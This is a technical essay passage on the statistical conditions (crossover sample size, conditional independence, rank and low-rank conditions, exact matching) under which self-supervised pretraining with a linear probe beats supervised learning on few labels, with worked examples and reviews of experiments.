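# When self-supervised pretraining beats supervised learning on a small labelled sample: the rank and low-rank conditions

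## What is being compared, and why few labels change the answer

Self-supervised pretraining first trains a model on unlabelled data to solve a pretext task. This is a prediction problem built from the data alone, such as filling in a hidden part of an image from the visible part. Labels come in only afterwards, to fit a simple predictor on the features the model learned. Ordinary supervised learning skips the first stage and fits a model directly to the labelled examples. Pretraining is appealing when labels are expensive and raw data is nearly free, but it does not always beat supervised learning, and whether it does depends heavily on the number of labels.

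Imaging flow cytometry is a typical case. It photographs cells one at a time as they stream past a detector, so a few experiments can yield millions of images. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (Yamachui Sitcheu, Fetescu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of more than 2.89 million images of immune cells, of which an immunologist labelled 9,186 by hand. The benchmark used 5,848 of the labelled images, in nine classes, and put 64% of those into a training set. Its hardest test kept 1% of the training labels, which left 37 images, or about four per class.

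With those 37 labels, the best supervised network trained from random weights scored 35.4% on macro F1, the average over the nine classes of a score that penalises both missed cells and false alarms. The best pretrained network, with its features frozen and a linear classifier fitted on top, scored 47.4%. The exact size of the gap is unreliable because both scores varied by five or six points between runs, and because the 47.4% is the best of 24 combinations of pretraining method and network, while the 35.4% is the best of only four supervised networks.

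With all of the roughly 3,700 training labels, supervised learning catches up. The best supervised network reached 89.3%, and the best linear classifier on frozen features reached 87.9%. But the 89.3% network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of everyday photographs, so this is not a clean reversal. The best supervised network that started from random weights reached 87.0%, slightly below the frozen features. The frozen features' twelve-point lead had shrunk to about nothing, as simple arithmetic would lead us to expect.

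### The two procedures

X1 is the visible part of an input, X2 is the hidden part, and Y is the label. There are n labelled examples and m unlabelled ones, and m is usually far larger than n. With K classes, Y is a list of K numbers, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so classification can be treated as regression.

The supervised procedure searches a chosen family of functions, such as linear functions of the input or neural networks of a given shape, for the one with the smallest average squared error on the n labelled pairs.

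The pretraining procedure, in the form that Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, goes like this:

1. Split each of the m unlabelled inputs into X1 and X2, and fit a function ψ that predicts X2 from X1 with the smallest average squared error.
2. Freeze ψ. For any input, ψ(X1) is now a fixed list of numbers, the learned features.
3. Run the n labelled inputs through ψ and fit a linear map W from ψ(X1) to Y. This map is the linear probe.
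4. For a new input, predict Wψ(X1).

With unlimited unlabelled data and a flexible enough model, step 1 yields the conditional mean E[X2 | X1], the average of the hidden part over all inputs that share the same visible part. The networks in the cell benchmark used a different pretext task, comparing altered copies of the same image, but the remaining steps were the same. Both versions use the labels only to fit W, whereas the supervised procedure uses them to fit the whole predictor.

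### Excess risk and its two parts

Even the best predictor makes errors when the input does not determine the label. Under squared error, that predictor is $f^*(X_1) = E[Y \mid X_1]$, which for classification is the list of class probabilities given the input. The excess risk of a fitted predictor $f$ is the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of $f^*$, and it equals $E\|f(X_1) - f^*(X_1)\|^2$.

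For a linear probe the excess risk splits into two pieces. The approximation error,

$$b = \min_W E\|f^*(X_1) - W\psi(X_1)\|^2,$$

is what remains with unlimited labels, because no linear function of the features matches the best predictor. If the features come out the same for a T cell that is signalling and a T cell that is not, no quantity of labels will let the probe separate them. The estimation error is the rest, and it arises because n noisy labels give only an estimate of the best W. The two pieces add up exactly, since the best linear fit leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the features. Lee and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the excess risk, which halves it for both procedures and leaves their ranking alone.

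### Covariance, rank, least squares and ridge

How large the estimation error gets depends on how many directions the features vary in, which can be fewer than the number of features. Take two features u and v, each with mean zero, where u has variance 1 and v always equals 2u. Plotted, the data lie on a line. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how they vary together:

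$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the points' coordinates are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. Here the eigenvalues are 5 (along the line) and 0 (across it). The rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, so this matrix has rank one even though the data have two features.

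Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error on the labelled data. In the example it predicts $w_1 u + w_2 v$, which equals $(w_1 + 2w_2)u$ because $v = 2u$, so the labels have to determine just one number, $w_1 + 2w_2$. This is harmless only if future points also lie on the line. Mourtada (2019) points out in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that if a sample falls inside a lower-dimensional subspace while new inputs can fall outside it, the data contain no information about the missing direction, and the error there can be arbitrarily large.

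Adding a little independent noise to v, with variance 0.01, changes the eigenvalues to about 5.008 and 0.002 and raises the rank to two. In least squares, the second direction adds as much to the prediction error as the first, which is perhaps surprising given how little the data vary along it. If the labels carry noise of variance σ² around the best predictor, n labels determine the slope along a direction with variance μ with an error variance of about $\sigma^2/(n\mu)$. A new input lies at a squared distance of about μ along that direction, so the slope error adds about $\sigma^2/(n\mu) \times \mu = \sigma^2/n$ to the prediction error. Because μ cancels, every direction with non-zero variance adds the same σ²/n, however small its variance.

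Ridge regression reduces this problem. It minimises squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights, and along a direction with eigenvalue μ it keeps a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the least-squares estimate. With λ = 0.1 it keeps 98% along the line and 2% across it. These fractions sum to almost exactly 1, so ridge in effect estimates one direction. The penalty also adds some bias. If the label did depend on the direction across the line, ridge would mostly miss it.

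### The crossover

Adding up σ²/n over d directions gives the basic cost of supervised least squares, for a single numerical label whose best predictor is linear in the d features:

$$\text{supervised excess risk} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} \quad \text{when } n \text{ is well above } d.$$

For Gaussian inputs the exact expected value is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$. It is larger because a small sample covers some directions thinly by chance, and the estimated slopes in those directions vary widely. Better fitting methods can't reduce it much. Mourtada proves that, whatever the distribution of the inputs, no method can guarantee an excess risk below $\sigma^2 d/(n-d+1)$ over all possible true coefficients. This bound holds even for a method designed with full knowledge of the input distribution, which is all that unlimited unlabelled data could reveal. So unlabelled data cannot help in the worst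 case. It helps only if the structure of the inputs is related to the label, and any proof that pretraining beats supervised learning has to assume such a relationship.

A pretrained model with r features that vary in r directions pays the approximation error and then estimates only r slopes:

$$\text{pretrained excess risk} \approx b + \frac{\sigma^2 r}{n}.$$

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the crossover, the number of labels at which they tie:

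$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2 (d-r)}{b}.$$

Pretraining has lower error than supervised learning below $n^*$ labels and higher error above it. The numerator of $n^*$ is the estimation error that the probe avoids by ignoring d − r directions, and the denominator is the error from ignoring them, which more labels do not reduce.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, work out the Gaussian case exactly for features that do not depend on the labelled sample. The probe's risk is $b + r(\sigma^2 + b)/(n-r-1)$. The b inside the bracket appears because the part of the signal that the features miss acts as additional noise in fitting the probe. The exact crossover is $d + 1 + \sigma^2(d-r)/b$, which is the rough formula plus d + 1.

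With σ² = 1, d = 100, r = 5 and b = 0.05, the rough crossover is 95/0.05 = 1,900 labels and the exact one is 2,001.

| Labels n | Supervised, rough | Supervised, exact | Pretrained, rough | Pretrained, exact | Pretrained, rough, b = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.500 | 1.010 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| 1,900 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
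| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

With 200 labels, the pretrained model's error is less than a sixth of the supervised model's by the rough formula and about a thirteenth by the exact one. With 5,000 labels, its error is two and a half times the supervised model's and close to its floor of 0.05, which more labels will not lower.

Halving b to 0.025 doubles the crossover to 3,800. With b = 0 there is no crossover, and pretraining keeps an advantage of about d/r, here a factor of 20, at every sample size well above d. Raising the number of features r from 5 to 50 lowers the crossover only from 1,900 to 1,000, but it quadruples the pretrained error at 200 labels, from 0.075 to 0.30. In this example, then, b mostly determines the sample size at which the advantage ends, while r determines how large the advantage is when labels are scarce.

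The supervised excess risk of 1.01 at n = 200 is a bit unfair to supervised learning. It can be worse than predicting the average label every time, and anyone with 200 labels and 100 features would use ridge regression, which avoids the worst of this error. Ridge narrows the gap at the left end of the curve, but how much depends on the size and direction of the true coefficients, so there is no equally simple formula.

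Sudjianto and Burakov checked their formulas by simulation on a small problem with d = 5, r = 3, σ² = 1.3 and b = 0.08, for which the predicted crossover is 38.5 labels. They averaged over 20,000 simulated training sets per setting, and 34 of the 36 averages matched the formulas to within their 95% intervals. When the inputs had heavier tails than the Gaussian, the formulas no longer matched at small n. The error of least squares on all five features was 35% higher than the formula predicted at n = 12, and 7% higher at n = 95. The formula favours supervised learning in this case, because extreme inputs increase estimation error and the supervised fit has more of it.

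### From the formula to real networks

*Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) similarly bounds the classification error on a fixed pool of images by C/n plus a floor. The floor grows with how often the random alterations used in pretraining, such as crops, link images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a ridge probe on frozen features reached 90.1% accuracy with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels. Accuracy barely improved with more labels, as b + σ²r/n predicts once the second term is small.

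A floor in squared error does not always mean a floor in accuracy, though. When Oberman simulated a graph of 6,000 points in ten classes, the squared-error floor rose in proportion to the links between classes, but the share of misclassified points with every label available stayed at zero. A classifier is correct whenever it gives the right class the highest probability, even if the probabilities are somewhat off. The crossover in accuracy may therefore come later than $n^*$, or never.

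The bigger gap between the formula and practice is on the supervised side, where real baselines are nonlinear networks, not linear regressions on 100 features. The networks in the cell benchmark have about 22 to 28 million parameters. The value of d that reflects their complexity is surely larger than 100 but much smaller than the parameter count. Setting d to 22 million and keeping the other numbers the same gives a crossover of 440 million labels, yet Yamachui Sitcheu and colleagues got supervised scores between 75% and 89% with roughly 3,700 labels. Nobody has a reliable way to determine the right d for a network, so $n^*$ is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the crossover than for predicting where it falls.

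A network also has its own approximation error $a$, which the formula sets to zero. Including it changes the crossover to $\sigma^2(d-r)/(b-a)$ when $b > a$. If $b \le a$, supervised learning never catches up. Both corrections favour pretraining when the supervised baseline is complicated or ill-suited to the problem.

Everything now hangs on b and r, and a toy experiment by Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, separates them nicely. They placed two classes on two intersecting discs in three dimensions and gave every method the same 15 labelled points. A supervised classifier got 70%. They then compressed the data to two features using between 10 and 1,000 unlabelled points, and fitted a linear classifier on those. Features from kernel principal component analysis, a classical method that keeps the directions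 of largest variance after a nonlinear transformation, got no more useful as unlabelled points accumulated. Features from VICReg, which trains a model to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same point, improved steadily. Both methods kept two features, so r was the same, and the difference came from how well a linear function of the features could express the label. (The most striking improvement used alterations that moved each point around within its own disc, which takes knowledge a practitioner would not normally have.)

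Whether b is small depends on whether the features keep every class distinguishable by one fixed linear map, which is the rank condition. A small r is less automatic than the example with r = 5 suggests. The features that predict X2 have as many coordinates as X2 does, and a hidden colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. The value of r stays small only if these coordinates vary in few directions, so whatever the features carry beyond the label must also fit in few dimensions, which is the low-rank condition. These two conditions are in tension. Predicting the brightness of a single hidden pixel gives r = 1, but a linear probe on that one feature cannot separate nine classes. Predicting most of the image may preserve every class along with thousands of directions unrelated to the label.

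## Checking whether the label explains what the two parts of the input share

Lee and colleagues were the first to prove that pretraining can beat supervised learning when the pretext task is to predict one part of an input from another. They assumed that the label accounts for everything the two parts have in common.

Their example is a classifier that sorts photographs into deserts, forests and seas, with colourisation as the pretext task. X1 is the greyscale photograph and X2 is the background colour. Someone who already knows that a photograph shows a desert will guess that the background is sandy yellow, and looking at the greyscale image hardly improves the guess. If X1 carried no further information about X2 in any class, then X1 and X2 would be conditionally independent given the label Y.

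### How predicting colours yields class probabilities

The proof is short. Assume there is enough unlabelled data for the learned features to equal E[X2 | X1].

1. For any data whatsoever, the average of X2 given X1 splits into averages within each class, weighted by how probable each class is:
$$E[X_2 \mid X_1] = \sum_y P(Y=y \mid X_1)\, E[X_2 \mid X_1, Y=y].$$
2. Conditional independence removes X1 from the last factor. What remains is $a_y = E[X_2 \mid Y=y]$, the mean of X2 in class y, which is the same for every input.
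3. The features are therefore a fixed linear mixture of the class probabilities:
$$E[X_2 \mid X_1] = \sum_y P(Y=y \mid X_1)\, a_y.$$
4. If the K class means are linearly independent, the matrix that has them as columns has rank K, and a fixed linear map undoes the mixing. Its output is the list of class probabilities, which is the best predictor f*. The approximation error b is zero.

Suppose the average background colours, as red, green and blue values, are (200, 170, 110) for deserts, (50, 90, 40) for forests and (40, 90, 150) for seas. If a grey photograph has a 70% chance of being a desert and a 30% chance of being a sea, the best colour prediction is (152, 146, 122). No other mixture of the three colours gives those values, so a linear probe can recover the probabilities from them.

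The rank requirement matters as much as the independence requirement. If we add a savanna class whose average colour lies exactly midway between desert and forest, a photograph that is certainly a savanna gets the same features as one that is equally likely to be a desert or a forest, and no probe can tell them apart.

The features may have thousands of coordinates, but since they are mixtures of K fixed vectors they vary in at most K directions. In the notation of the crossover formula, r is at most K and b is zero. Lee and colleagues prove that the excess risk is then at most of order

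$$\frac{K\sigma^2}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, with high probability, once n is well above K. There is therefore no crossover, and the probe keeps an advantage of roughly d/K over supervised least squares. (The theorem also assumes that the rescaled features do not have heavy tails.)

The pretext model must be flexible for b to reach zero. Lee and colleagues show that if it can form only linear functions of a given set of features, the approximation error is the same as with those features. Pretraining then reduces only the estimation error, which depends on K instead of the number of given features.

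Practitioners usually keep the output of a network's encoder, a compressed internal summary, and discard the decoder that turns it into predicted pixels. Lee and colleagues argue that the result also holds for the encoder's output. If X1 is conditionally independent of X2 given the label, it is also conditionally independent of any function of X2. One such function is the decoder's inverse, so the encoder is in effect solving a pretext task whose target is that inverse applied to X2. This requires a decoder that can be inverted without magnifying small errors.

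### Two Gaussian clusters

Lee and colleagues' simplest example has a label Y that is +1 or −1. X1 is a Gaussian cloud centred on Yμ1, X2 is a Gaussian cloud centred on Yμ2, and the noise in the two is independent. With equally common labels, the best predictor of Y from X1 works out as

$$E[Y \mid X_1] = \tanh(\mu_1 \cdot X_1),$$

an S-shaped curve. It is 0.76 where μ1·X1 equals 1 and 0.96 where μ1·X1 equals 2, so no linear function of X1 can match it. The label is not linear in X2 either, for the same reason. But the features are

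$$E[X_2 \mid X_1] = \tanh(\mu_1 \cdot X_1)\, \mu_2,$$

and the label predictor is just $\mu_2 \cdot E[X_2 \mid X_1] / \|\mu_2\|^2$, which is linear in them. Pretraining has already found both the direction μ1 and the curve. With 50 dimensions in X1, a supervised model would need labels to estimate a 50-dimensional direction, whereas the probe needs them to estimate one number.

The class means μ2 and −μ2 have rank one, so the example breaks the rank-K condition as stated. It still works because the two class probabilities sum to one, so either one determines the other. Du and Xiang (2024), in *Low-Rank Approximation of Structural Redundancy for Self-Supervised Learning*, handle this by dropping one class from the label vector. For a probe with an intercept, the K − 1 differences between one class mean and the others must then be linearly independent. Here the only difference is 2μ2, so any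 non-zero μ2 meets this requirement.

### When the label explains only part of it

Exact conditional independence is a lot to ask for. Filling in the front of a building from the rest of the photograph is a more typical pretext task, and knowing that the label is "building" does not get anyone very far with it. Lee and colleagues therefore allow a hidden variable Z with M possible values, such as combinations of architectural style, location and window positions. Nobody has to observe or label Z, because it appears only in the proof. They then measure how much dependence Y and Z together fail to explain:

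$$\epsilon_{CI}^2 = E\,\big\|\, E[X_2 \mid X_1] - E\big[\,E[X_2 \mid Y, Z] \,\big|\, X_1\big] \big\|^2.$$

The first term inside the norm is the best prediction of X2 from X1. The second is also a prediction of X2, but X1 is used only to estimate the probability of each combination of Y and Z. The mean of X2 for each combination is then averaged, weighted by those probabilities. If X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given Y and Z, the two predictions are equal and ε_CI is zero.

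The bound also depends on the pretext error ε_pre², which is the average squared distance between the features the model learned and the ideal ones. It depends as well on the strength of correlation β, which measures how strongly X2 varies with Y and Z. Formally, 1/β is the size of the linear map that recovers the label from the covariances between X2 and the combinations of Y and Z. In the two-cluster example, β is the length of μ2.

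Their main theorem (Theorem 4.2) says that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{excess risk} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2 d_2}{n} + \frac{\epsilon_{CI}^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{\epsilon_{pre}^2}{\beta^2},$$

provided that both n and m are well above d2. The term σ²d2/n is the estimation error. It involves d2, the full dimension of the pretext target, because leftover dependence can spread the features over every direction; keeping only the top KM principal components brings it down to σ²KM/n. The rest bounds the approximation error b, so more labels do not reduce it. More unlabelled data reduces ε_pre but leaves ε_CI alone, since ε_CI is a property of the data and the choice of pretext task.

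Both errors are divided by β² because the probe needs large weights when the correlation is weak. Suppose μ2 has length 0.1 in the two-cluster example. The features then vary between −0.1 and 0.1 along μ2, and the probe has to multiply them by ten to recover a label between −1 and 1. An error of 0.05 in the features becomes an error of 0.5 in the prediction, so the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.25. Only the ratio ε_CI/β is meaningful, since doubling every pixel value doubles both ε_CI and β.

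If Z were (X1, X2), the two parts would be independent given Z for any data. This choice is ruled out because X2 must correlate with every combination of Y and Z in a linearly independent way, which is impossible unless d2 is at least KM. A more detailed Z lowers ε_CI, but it also increases KM and usually lowers β, because X2 distinguishes the finer combinations less clearly.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, which can be very loose. Suppose X2 consists of two numbers, a noisy copy of the label and the brightness of the visible part, with the brightness unrelated to the label. The features are then the class probability and the brightness, and the probe can give the brightness zero weight, so b is zero. Yet ε_CI² is the entire variance of the brightness, and measuring brightness in smaller units can make it arbitrarily large. A large ε_CI therefore doesn't prove that pretraining will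 fail. Du and Xiang point out that conditional independence is sufficient but not necessary for b = 0, and they derive the exact condition.

### Two halves of a document

Every quantity in the theorem can be worked out for a topic model of text. In this model, each document has its own mixture of K topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. For each word in the document, the model draws a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. The model is standard, though crude because it does not account for word order.

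The pretext task is to predict the word frequencies in the second half of a document from the first half. The two halves are independent given the document's topic proportions. The expected word frequencies in the second half are a linear function of these proportions, with the topics' word distributions as coefficients. The features are therefore a fixed matrix times the expected topic proportions given the first half. The argument for class probabilities applies again, with topics in place of classes. The label can be any number that depends linearly on the topic proportions, plus noise.

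A topic mixture can take infinitely many values, so using it as Z would make M infinite and the bound useless. But Lee and colleagues prove that a hidden variable with only K values is enough to make the two halves uncorrelated, which gives ε_CI = 0. The number of labels needed is then of order K, while a regression on raw word frequencies must estimate a weight for every word in the vocabulary.

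They also bound 1/β, which can be large when some topics are much rarer than others or when topics use nearly the same words. A common assumption in this literature is that every topic has an "anchor" word that has probability at least p in that topic and never occurs in any other. This rules out the second case.

### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues first simulated Gaussian classes with random centres, 50 dimensions in X1 and 40 in X2. They built X2 as a weighted average of a conditionally independent vector and X1, so the weight on X1 controlled how badly conditional independence failed. With 4,000 unlabelled and 1,000 labelled examples, the probe's error rose linearly with the number of classes, as Kσ²/n predicts. It also rose linearly with ε_CI, which they count as agreement with the theorem, though the theorem contains ε_CI squared and would more naturally predict a curve.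 With exact conditional independence and two classes, the error fell in proportion to 1/n, and the features beat a linear regression on X1 throughout.

These simulations use data built to suit the theory. A more realistic test used American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, with the year as the label. The pretext task was to fill in the central 64 by 64 pixels, roughly the face, from the surrounding border of a 128 by 128 image. The inpainting model was trained on all the training portraits without their dates. A linear model then learned to predict the year from the filled-in face, using a smaller set of dated portraits. It was more accurate than linear models fitted directly to the border or to the real face. It also beat ResNet18, a standard image network with about as many parameters as the inpainting model, trained to predict the year from the border. Given every label, ResNet18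 was off by 6.89 years on average, close to the best result then known.

I would not give much weight to the win over ResNet18, because that network was given only the border of each portrait, and anyone with dated portraits would train on the whole picture.

 The comparison does show that features from a pretext task can carry over to a label that played no part in training them.

The same portraits give a rough test of ε_CI. Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with a linear pretext model and two labels, the year and the sitter's gender, both scaled to unit variance. The dependence between face and border that the label left unexplained was 9.32 for gender and 8.15 for the year, and the prediction error was also higher for gender. This fits the theory, but it compares only two labels, and the error may be higher for gender because the border contains less information about gender than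 about the year.

Their text experiment used movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with positive or negative sentiment as the label. X1 was the word counts of a review over a vocabulary of 13,848 words, and X2 was a 300-dimensional summary of a review. To enforce conditional independence, they took X1 and X2 from two different reviews drawn at random from the same class. The learned features beat the raw word counts, especially with few labels. Pairing reviews by a finer five-point rating, which plays the role of a hidden Z, also helped, though less. But pairing reviews by sentiment requires knowing their sentiment, so this pretraining was not self-supervised. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when the condition holds, but not how often it holds.

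### Does it ever hold in practice?

The label rarely explains everything the two parts of the input share, as Lee and colleagues say. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) raises the same objection to assuming independence between two altered copies of one image. Both copies come from the same photograph, so they share much more than its class, and measurements with a pretrained encoder supported this.

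Du and Xiang point out that the proof uses only the average of X2, so it needs a slightly weaker condition, that X1 does not change this average once the label is fixed. They consider even this unrealistic, because it means that X1 helps to predict X2 only through the label, as if the pretext and downstream tasks were the same problem. When a model fills in a missing patch of a photograph, background objects that may have nothing to do with the label also help it.

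One response is to alter the data until the two parts of the input are independent given the label. Teng, Huang and He (2021), in *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?*, studied using some of the labelled examples to train a function f, with the pretext task then predicting X2 from f(X1). The training objective rewards f(X1) for predicting the label linearly and penalises it, with weight λ, for predicting X2. With unlimited data, this in some cases produces an f(X1) that keeps the label information and is uncorrelated with X2 given the label.

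This method can fail badly when there are few labels. If f(X1) has more dimensions than there are labelled examples, a linear map can fit those labels perfectly for almost any f, so the labels no longer constrain f. Minimising the objective then amounts to minimising the penalty, and the simplest way to stop f(X1) from predicting X2 is to discard everything X1 and X2 share, including information about the label. Training the probe on more labels cannot recover that information. Teng and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even with unlimited unlabelled data, and that a more flexible f needs more labels to avoid them. In a small synthetic problem, their method worked once f was trained on enough labelled examples.

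It did not work on CIFAR-10. Their baseline pretrained a network on 30,000 unlabelled images to predict how far each image had been rotated, then fitted a linear classifier on the frozen features. The altered version first trained the first half of the network as f. With 15,000 labelled images for training f, the accuracies were:

| Network | Ordinary pretraining | Altered, λ = 0.001 | Altered, λ = 1 | Altered, λ = 10 |
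|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 74.3% | 44.5% | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Double size | 77.9% | 38.7% | 26.9% | 16.9% |

Accuracy falls as the penalty grows, which is consistent with the theory. But even at λ = 0.001, where the penalty has very little weight, accuracy is 30 points below the baseline. Much of this drop probably comes from training half the network on a poor objective and then freezing it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this method than against seeking independence in general.

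### What to ask of a candidate pretext task

It is easier to choose a pretext task that suits the label than to fix one that doesn't. A good start is to ask how much the visible part would still help predict the hidden part if the label were already known. For the background colours of deserts, forests and seas, it would help little, which is close to the theory's ideal case.

That question is not enough by itself, because a column of random noise passes it perfectly. Noise is independent of X1 given any label, and features trained to predict it are worthless. So the averages of X2 also have to differ between classes, with no class average a blend of the others. Zaiem, Parcollet and colleagues (2021), in *Pretext Tasks Selection for Multitask Self-Supervised Audio Representation Learning*, make the point with colourisation. It suits a label that separates blue skies from yellow deserts, and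 it may be of little use if all the classes share a palette. (They set aside the fact that colouring a picture also involves finding the edges of objects, which can help with many labels.)

The dependence that remains once the label is known can be estimated approximately from data. Zaiem and colleagues consider ε_CI impractical to compute for speech recordings of varying length. The same group's earlier paper, *Conditional Independence for Pretext Task Selection in Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid, 2021), uses a substitute score that needs labelled examples but no training. The method groups recordings by label and checks, within each group, whether recordings that resemble each other also have similar values of the pretext target. A low score means the target is close to conditionally independent of the recording given the label.

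They scored seven candidate targets, such as loudness and pitch, and then pretrained a model with each. The rank correlation between the score and the final error was 0.93 for recognising speech sounds and 0.48 for recognising speakers. Models that combined the best-scoring targets had error rates of 15.35% for speech sounds and 6.40% for speakers, against 16.77% and 7.33% for the worst-scoring ones. The correlations are imprecise because there were only seven targets. Speech researchers already considered all seven useful, so the noise problem did not arise.

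In inpainting, the label alone almost never explains a missing patch, so we also need to estimate how many values a hidden variable would need before the rest of the picture stopped helping to predict the patch. Suppose the label separates two kinds of building, and five styles and four window layouts account for everything else that the visible and missing parts share. That gives 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 combinations. With σ² = 1 and 200 labels, the estimation error is about 40/200 = 0.20, compared with 0.01 if the label had explained everything and 0.50 for supervised regression on 100 features. Pretraining still has a lower error than supervised regression, but by a much smaller margin. If the missing patch also depends on the trees, the weather and the parked cars, each of them multiplies the number of combinations, which soon exceeds the number of labels.

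## Checking that the label can be recovered from the learned features

A pretext task can badly violate conditional independence and still lose no information about the label. Du and Xiang worked out exactly when the approximation error b is zero, which they call exact matching.

### The encoding matrix

Suppose someone has seen the visible part x and also knows the label y. Their best guess at the hidden part is the average E[X2 | X1 = x, Y = y], a list of d2 numbers. There is one such list for each class, and the encoding matrix C(x) has these K lists as its columns. Multiplying C(x) by Y picks out the column of the correct class:

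$$X_2 = C(X_1)\,Y + N.$$

N is the part of X2 that remains unpredictable, and it averages to zero whatever X1 and Y are. So far this assumes nothing about the data. As before, the learned features average the columns, weighted by the class probabilities f*(x):

$$E[X_2 \mid X_1 = x] = C(x)\, f^*(x).$$

Under conditional independence, C(x) is the same matrix for every x. Otherwise, it can change with x, but some changes do not harm a linear probe.

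If some of the earlier photographs of deserts, forests and seas are overexposed, conditional independence fails. Overexposure adds the same amount t to the red, green and blue values of the background. Since t can be worked out from the greyscale picture, that picture helps to predict the colours even when the label is known. A photograph with a 70% chance of being a desert and a 30% chance of being a sea has the features (152, 146, 122) without overexposure and (172, 166, 142) with t = 20.

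But the exposure cancels in red minus green and in green minus blue, which are 6 and 24 in both cases. When the class is certain, these two differences are (30, 60) for desert, (−40, 50) for forest and (−50, −60) for sea. These three points form a triangle, and any point inside it is a mixture of the corners in only one way. A linear probe with an intercept therefore recovers the class probabilities at every exposure.

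### The exact condition

Exact matching requires a single matrix W that turns the features into the class probabilities for every x:

$$W\,C(x)\, f^*(x) = f^*(x).$$

Proposition 5 of Du and Xiang shows that exact matching holds if and only if some fixed W satisfies W C(x) = I + O(x), where I is the identity matrix and O(x) f*(x) = 0. Requiring W C(x) = I would be slightly too strict, because different matrices C(x) can give the same features. For example, if the class probabilities at x are (0.7, 0.3), the row (3, −7) multiplies them to zero, so adding it to a row of C(x) changes the matrix but not the features.

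Their Lemma 6 describes the encoding matrices that pass. With all K classes encoded, there is exact matching if and only if, again up to a vanishing term,

$$C(x) = A \begin{bmatrix} I_K \\ R(x) \end{bmatrix}$$

for some invertible d2 × d2 matrix A that does not depend on x. The identity block has K rows and preserves every class. The block R(x) has the other d2 − K rows and holds the redundancy, which helps to predict X2 but adds nothing to predicting the label. R(x) can be any function of x at all. (Its size affects how many labels the probe needs, which is the subject of the next section.)

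The proof takes a few lines, provided that no class's probability is a fixed linear combination of the others.

1. If W turns the features into f*(x) for every x, its K rows must be linearly independent.
2. So W can be extended, by adding d2 − K further rows, to an invertible square matrix B.
3. Multiplying the features by B gives f*(x) in the first K positions and some other numbers r(x) in the rest.
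4. Let every column of R(x) equal r(x). The class probabilities sum to one, so R(x) f*(x) = r(x), and A is the inverse of B.
5. In the other direction, if C(x) has the stated form, the first K rows of the inverse of A are a W that works.

Exact matching therefore means that the features are a vector of the class probabilities and some other numbers, multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix. Because the matrix mixes these numbers together, each feature on its own may be only weakly related to the label. If A is the identity, the probe can use only the first K features, but in general it needs non-zero weights on all of them. A probe that uses only a few features can miss a label that a linear combination of all of them would recover perfectly.

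Du and Xiang give a small example in which the redundancy cancels. Let X1 be a number between −1 and 1, let the probability of the label be X1², and let the two learned features be

$$\left(-X_1^2 + \sin X_1,\;\; 0.5 \sin X_1\right).$$

The sine is redundant and is mixed into the only feature that contains the square, but the weights (−1, 2) still recover X1² exactly, since X1² − sin X1 + sin X1 = X1². If the features are X1 and 0.5 cos X1 instead, no weights give X1². However, with X1 spread evenly over its range, the probe 2 − 2 cos X1 stays within 0.09 of X1² everywhere, and its average squared error is under 1% of the variance of X1². When there is no exact match, b can therefore be arbitrarily small but not zero.

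### When the redundancy is added on top

The overexposed photographs are a case of what Du and Xiang call the partially linear model:

$$X_2 = A_1 Y + A_2\, a(X_1) + N.$$

The columns of A1 are the class means, a(X1) is a list of redundant quantities, and the columns of A2 are the directions in which those quantities shift X2. X1 predicts X2 through a(X1) even when the label is known, so conditional independence fails whenever a(X1) varies. The match is still exact if the columns of A1 and A2 are together linearly independent, because the probe can then measure the label along directions that the redundant quantities do not affect. The function a can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

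In the photographs, a(X1) is the exposure t and A2 is the single column (1, 1, 1). An intercept acts as a fourth coordinate of X2 that always equals 1, which gives just enough coordinates for the three class means and the one exposure direction.

Three colour numbers are no longer enough if there is one more kind of redundancy. Suppose evening light adds some amount to red and takes the same amount from blue. The only combination of the colours that neither exposure nor evening light changes is red − 2 × green + blue, which is −30 for deserts, −90 for forests and 10 for seas. A photograph that is 40% likely to be a forest and 60% likely to be a sea also gives −30, so the probe can't distinguish it from one that is certainly a desert. Predicting a larger patch, with more than three numbers, would usually fix this. As a rule, the hidden part needs at least K − 1 coordinates for K classes, plus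 one for each independent direction of redundancy, unless the redundant quantities are linear functions of the class probabilities.

### The dropped class

The version of the lemma above encodes all K classes. Du and Xiang leave one class out of the label vector, which causes a small error in their derivation. They write the average of X2 given X1 and Y as a sum over the K − 1 classes they keep. For an input from the dropped class, every entry of Y is zero, so the sum is zero too. The identity therefore holds only if X2 averages zero in the dropped class, for every x. If the seas were the dropped class, their background would have to be black on average, but it is (40, 90, 150).

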